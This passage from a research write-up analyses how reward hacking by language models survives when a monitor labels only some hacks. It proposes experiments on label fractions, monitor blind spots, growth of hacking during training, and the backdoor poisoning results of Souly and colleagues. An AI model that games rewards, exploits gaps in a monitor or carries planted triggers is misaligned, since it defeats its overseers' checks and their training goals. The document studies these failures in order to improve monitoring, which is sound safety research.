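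Terminal Wrench could connect the two kinds of evidence, because its transcripts are fixed but its outcome is a hack rate. Training on the same transcripts with 50%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the hacks labelled would show how the hacking that survives ablation depends on the fraction labelled when there is no feedback from reward. Repeating the sweep in reinforcement learning would show what that feedback adds.

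## Finding where the residual rises sharply

A finer sweep might reveal a label fraction below which residual hacking climbs quickly. An apparent jump might also come from an ordinary curve that only looks steep, or from one unlucky training run. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a definition of a sharp rise that the data could fail to meet.

### A test for a sharp rise

We can call a rise in the residual sharp if the change in the curve's slope is too large to come from variation between seeds and appears in both the raw hack rate and its log-odds.

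Raw rates and log-odds can each mislead when used alone. Suppose the residual is 1.8%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% at five evenly spaced label fractions. The raw rate rises by 10 points and then by 38, which looks like a threshold, but the log-odds are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, rising by the same amount at every step. Near zero, log-odds can make a small change look large. A residual that rises from 0.01% to 1% jumps by 4.6 in log-odds, but hacking has increased by less than one percentage point.

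The slope should be measured as the change in the residual per percentage point of hacks missed. Recall settings of 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% miss 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% of detectable hacks. On a graph that spaces these settings evenly, a residual that rises in proportion to the hacks missed, such as 2%, 22%, 32% and 38%, would seem to level off.

Suppose the residuals of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. We draw a line through the average residuals at 50% and 25% recall and extend it to 10% recall. With three runs per setting, the average at 10% would have to be about 26 points above the line to count as a bend at the usual 95% level. With ten runs per setting, 13 points would be enough.

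### Why four recall levels can't place the rise

The sweep by Ward and colleagues had four recall levels and three seeds, so it can at best bracket where a sharp rise begins. If the average residuals were 2%, 2%, 2% and 30%, from highest to lowest recall, the rise would have to begin between 25% and 10% recall. A line that bends at 25% recall and rises 1.9 points for each further point of recall lost would fit these averages exactly, as would one that bends at 12% and rises 14 points per point lost. Many smooth curves would fit too.

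The bracket is also measured in recall. Because of the blind spots, it corresponds to a starting label fraction between 20% and 8% in the addition task, but between 5% and 2% in the questions about objects. No setting had recall below 10%, so it is unknown whether the residual would have kept rising.

### A design that could place it

A two-stage sweep would do better.

1. Train models at label fractions of 100%, 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 0%, with three seeds each.
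2. Find the two neighbouring fractions between which the slope changes most. Choose six closely spaced fractions that span this interval, and train ten new models at each.
3. Fit a smooth curve, such as a parabola, and a broken line made of two straight pieces to the new results.
4. Generate many artificial sweeps from the smooth curve, with the same variation between seeds, and fit both shapes to each. If the broken line rarely beats the smooth curve by as much as it did in the real data, the bend is probably real.

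The simulation is necessary because the position of the bend in a broken line is fitted to the data, including the noise, so an ordinary significance test would produce too many false thresholds. The second stage needs new seeds because the experimenter chose the interval where the first results looked steep, and some of that steepness may have been due to chance.

If a model never hacks in the test, its log-odds of hacking are minus infinity. A common fix is to add half a hack and half an honest attempt to the counts, but the result then depends on the number of attempts. No hacks in 100 attempts gives −5.3, while no hacks in 1,000 gives −7.6. Every model therefore needs the same number of test attempts, and ideally the fit should use the raw counts instead of the adjusted log-odds.

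Averaging across runs can also hide a threshold. If every model hacks either constantly or hardly at all, and the share that hacks constantly is one in ten at a label fraction of 20%, five in ten at 15% and nine in ten at 10%, the average residual still rises smoothly. Plotting the share of runs above some limit, such as a 10% hack rate, would show how many models hack often at each label fraction.

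The two stages total 78 runs. For Ward and colleagues, a toy run takes 1 to 2.5 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, and six runs can share one processor at that speed. The sweep would therefore take about 13 to 33 hours on one processor. In Countdown-Code, where a run takes 2 to 4 hours, the sweep would take 156 to 312 hours with runs done one at a time.

### The swapped blind spot

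Routing has failed most clearly so far with the reversed addition monitor, where the model still hacked about 60% of the time. Ward and colleagues also swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in the city and persona tasks, but routing still kept hacking mostly near zero there.

They suggest that the city and persona tasks held up because a substantial share of hacks remained detectable. The two tasks' starting hack rates allow a rough check of this explanation. The task with questions about objects is also a useful comparison, even though they didn't swap its monitor.

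| Task | Monitor | Starting label fraction | Hacking after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put by a persona | Swapped | 67% | Mostly near zero |
| Questions about cities | Swapped | 41% | Mostly near zero |
| Questions about objects | Original | 20% | Roughly zero |
| Adding two numbers | Swapped | 19% | About 60% |

The persona result is a weak test because the swap raised that task's starting label fraction from 33% to 67%. The city result is more informative because that task's fraction fell from 59% to 41%.

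Both tasks in the last two rows started with about a fifth of hacks detectable, but routing worked in one and failed in the other, so the starting label fraction doesn't determine the residual. A threshold just below 20% could in principle separate the two tasks, but the starting rates are too imprecise to establish a difference of one percentage point.

Both tasks use the same four filler words, and the swap gave addition almost the same blind spot as the object task, where the monitor misses only "indeed" on its own. So the difference between the tasks probably doesn't arise because the flagged hacks resembled the missed ones more closely in the object task.

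Answers that combine "indeed" with another filler word may explain the difference. The object monitor flags these mixed answers, so it can detect answers that earn the full bonus. Ward and colleagues describe the addition swap only briefly and don't say whether the new monitor flagged mixed answers too. If it missed every answer containing "indeed", the model could earn the full bonus without being flagged, and the realised label fraction could have fallen well below 19%. If it flagged mixed answers, the fraction probably started above 19% and rose, which makes the failure harder to explain. The flag counts from the training run would show which happened.

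### Quarantined parameters that learn too little, too late

One possible cause of a sharp rise is that the quarantined parameters get too few labelled hacks early in training. They then never build up the lead they need to absorb missed hacks or make those hacks less surprising. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" behaviour, in which the starting point has a lasting influence on what reinforcement learning strengthens. The log-odds model with compounding absorption also becomes steep for this reason.

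If this explanation is right, training the quarantined adapter on labelled hacks earlier should move the rise to a lower label fraction. An experimenter could train the adapter on a few hundred labelled hacks before reinforcement learning begins, then repeat the sweep. They could also keep the overall label fraction at 10% but place most of the flags in the first part of the run. If neither change moves the rise, it has another cause.

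The swapped addition task is some evidence that routing didn't fail simply because there were too few labels. If the starting hack rates apply to the whole first batch of 512 attempts, the swapped monitor would have flagged about 14 hacks, compared with 8 for the object monitor. So the quarantined adapter had more labelled examples in the task where routing failed, at least at the start.

### Missed hacks that share no features with labelled ones

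Ward and colleagues note that routing can fail if what the quarantined parameters learn from detected hacks doesn't generalise to undetected ones. The residual could then rise sharply when the monitor stops detecting the last kind of hack that has much in common with the kinds it already misses.

How far training on some hacks generalises to others depends on the model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. It fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B succeeded on about 35% of the test problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, but Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

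Qwen could therefore find many of the unfamiliar exploits but was not inclined to use them. The inclination matters more for routing, because inoculation depends on how likely the missed hack is under the training prompts, and 5% is fairly low. Labels on a few kinds of hack might then protect a GPT-OSS model better than a Qwen model, even at the same label fraction. But weak generalisation also helps, because a model that learns one missed hack is less likely to pick up others from it.

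If this explanation is right, then at the same label fraction the residual should be higher when the experimenter hides whole kinds of hack than when the monitor misses hacks at random. The experimenter can also test the explanation with less compute, without a sweep, by training only the quarantined adapter on the labelled kinds, switching it on, and measuring how much more likely the missed kinds become.

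### Missed hacks that multiply

The remaining explanation is the feedback specific to reinforcement learning, in which rewarded hacks that the monitor misses become more common.

Several recent papers describe this growth with equations from evolutionary biology. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives one in which a response's probability changes in proportion to its current probability multiplied by the combined effect of everything the model trained on in that step. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success (here, reward). In a small policy trained with GRPO, where every term can be calculated exactly, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the equation closely matched these changes.

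This kind of growth can produce a threshold. Filtering is the simplest case because only missed hacks reinforce hacking. The table below is an illustration, not a published result. At each step, the log-odds of hacking rise in proportion to the share of hacks missed and to p(1 − p), where p is the current hack rate. The hack rate starts at 1%, and the run length was chosen so that the sharp rise appears in the table.

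| Share of hacks missed | Final hack rate with filtering | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9% | −4.0 |
| 30% | 3.3% | −3.4 |
| 40% | 11% | −2.1 |
| 50% | 89% | +2.1 |
| 60% | 97% | +3.4 |

The residual rises sharply on both scales between 40% and 50% missed. A rare hack spreads slowly because the model seldom produces it. As the hack's rate climbs from 1% to 90%, about 78% of the time passes before it reaches 10%, so a slightly faster start determines whether the hack takes over before the run ends. In a run twice as long, the same rise would come between 20% and 25% missed. GRPO would probably make the rise less sharp, because dividing by the spread of rewards gives rare successes larger updates.

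Routing largely breaks this loop when the misses are random, because training reinforces flagged and missed hacks alike. The trick therefore spreads at about the same speed at every label fraction. The label fraction mainly affects how learning is divided between the two sets of parameters, which is why the equal-push version of the log-odds model has no threshold.

The loop can still operate in two cases. In the toy sweep's anchor updates, the shared parameters' own hacks could multiply once recall fell below the break-even point. In the second case, a hack that the monitor never flags can grow from a low rate while updating both adapters, so the residual may rise suddenly as the run gets longer, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

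If missed hacks multiply, a longer run should move the rise to a higher label fraction, so changing the run length is a good test. The failure in the swapped addition task fits this explanation only loosely. Its missed hacks started at 11.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% in the object task, and Ward and colleagues trained on it for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Repeating the swap with 1,000 steps would be an easy check.

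Existing theory doesn't predict where the residual would rise sharply. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to a routed run, it might show whether missed hacks, anchor updates or something else made the shared parameters produce more hacking. But it describes how traits spread in general and gives no formula for a critical label fraction.

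*Physics of RL* reports a threshold for a different behaviour, reasoning about how to get reward. In its toy model, whether this reasoning takes over depends on how likely it was at the start and how varied the training tasks are. More variety can offset a lower starting probability, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. If residual hacking behaves similarly, the critical label fraction will change with the starting hack rate and the training tasks.

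### Count or share of missed hacks

The residual might depend on how many hacks the monitor missed, whatever their share of the total, so the label fraction may not be the right quantity for the horizontal axis.

The strongest evidence for counting examples, rather than measuring their share of the data, comes from data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller.

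If missed hacks worked the same way, larger training runs would need better monitors. Suppose 250 missed hacks were enough to teach the behaviour. In a run with 1,000 hacks, the monitor would have to label more than 75% of them to miss fewer than 250. In a run with 100,000 hacks, it would have to label more than 99.75%. Routing should raise the number of misses that can be tolerated, but the required fraction would still increase with the length of the run.

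Khalifa and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their warm-up datasets with 5%, 10% and 20% hacks. They argue that the share of hacks caused the differences in later hacking, because every dataset had 2,000 solutions. But the number of hacks also rose, from 100 to 400, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

Comparing two of the experiments suggests that the share of hacks in the warm-up data matters more than the number. The main warm-up dataset had about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions (1.2%), and Llama-3.2-3B then hacked less than 20% of the time during reinforcement learning. When the warm-up data had only 100 hacks among 2,000 solutions (5%), the same model reached about 80%. However, the larger dataset also gave the model nearly eight times as many solutions to learn from, so it may have hacked less because it had become better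 at solving the problems.

These findings may be compatible, because the two groups diluted the bad examples with different kinds of data. The extra text in the poisoning experiments was unrelated to the trigger, so it put little pressure on the model to unlearn the response. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered most. But they always included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, and varied the amount of harmless, unrelated data. In Countdown-Code, the extra examples were honest solutions to the same kind of puzzle, which compete directly with the hack.

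Reward hacking during reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, since the model produces both honest attempts and hacks in response to the same prompts. The share of missed hacks among the unflagged attempts at a task may therefore matter more than the total number of missed hacks. Training on thousands of unrelated tasks as well might do little to dilute them.

The timing of the misses may also matter. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. If that also holds for hacks, 200 misses spread over 200 batches would cause more hacking than 200 misses in ten batches. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the attack, so misses near the end of a run might leave more hacking in the final model than equally effective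 misses near the beginning.

A small experiment with fixed transcripts could separate the effect of the number of missed hacks from the effect of their share. It would keep the labelled hacks the same and vary only the unlabelled hacks and the honest solutions.

| Unlabelled hacks | Unlabelled transcripts in total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 1.25% |
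| 400 | 8,000 | 5% |

If the number of missed hacks determines the residual, the two datasets with 100 hacks should give the same result despite their different sizes, whereas the two datasets with 5% should match if the share determines it. The larger datasets need either more training steps or fewer passes through the data, so an experimenter should try both. Repeating the four combinations with unrelated transcripts instead of the extra honest solutions would test whether the kind of dilution explains the disagreement.
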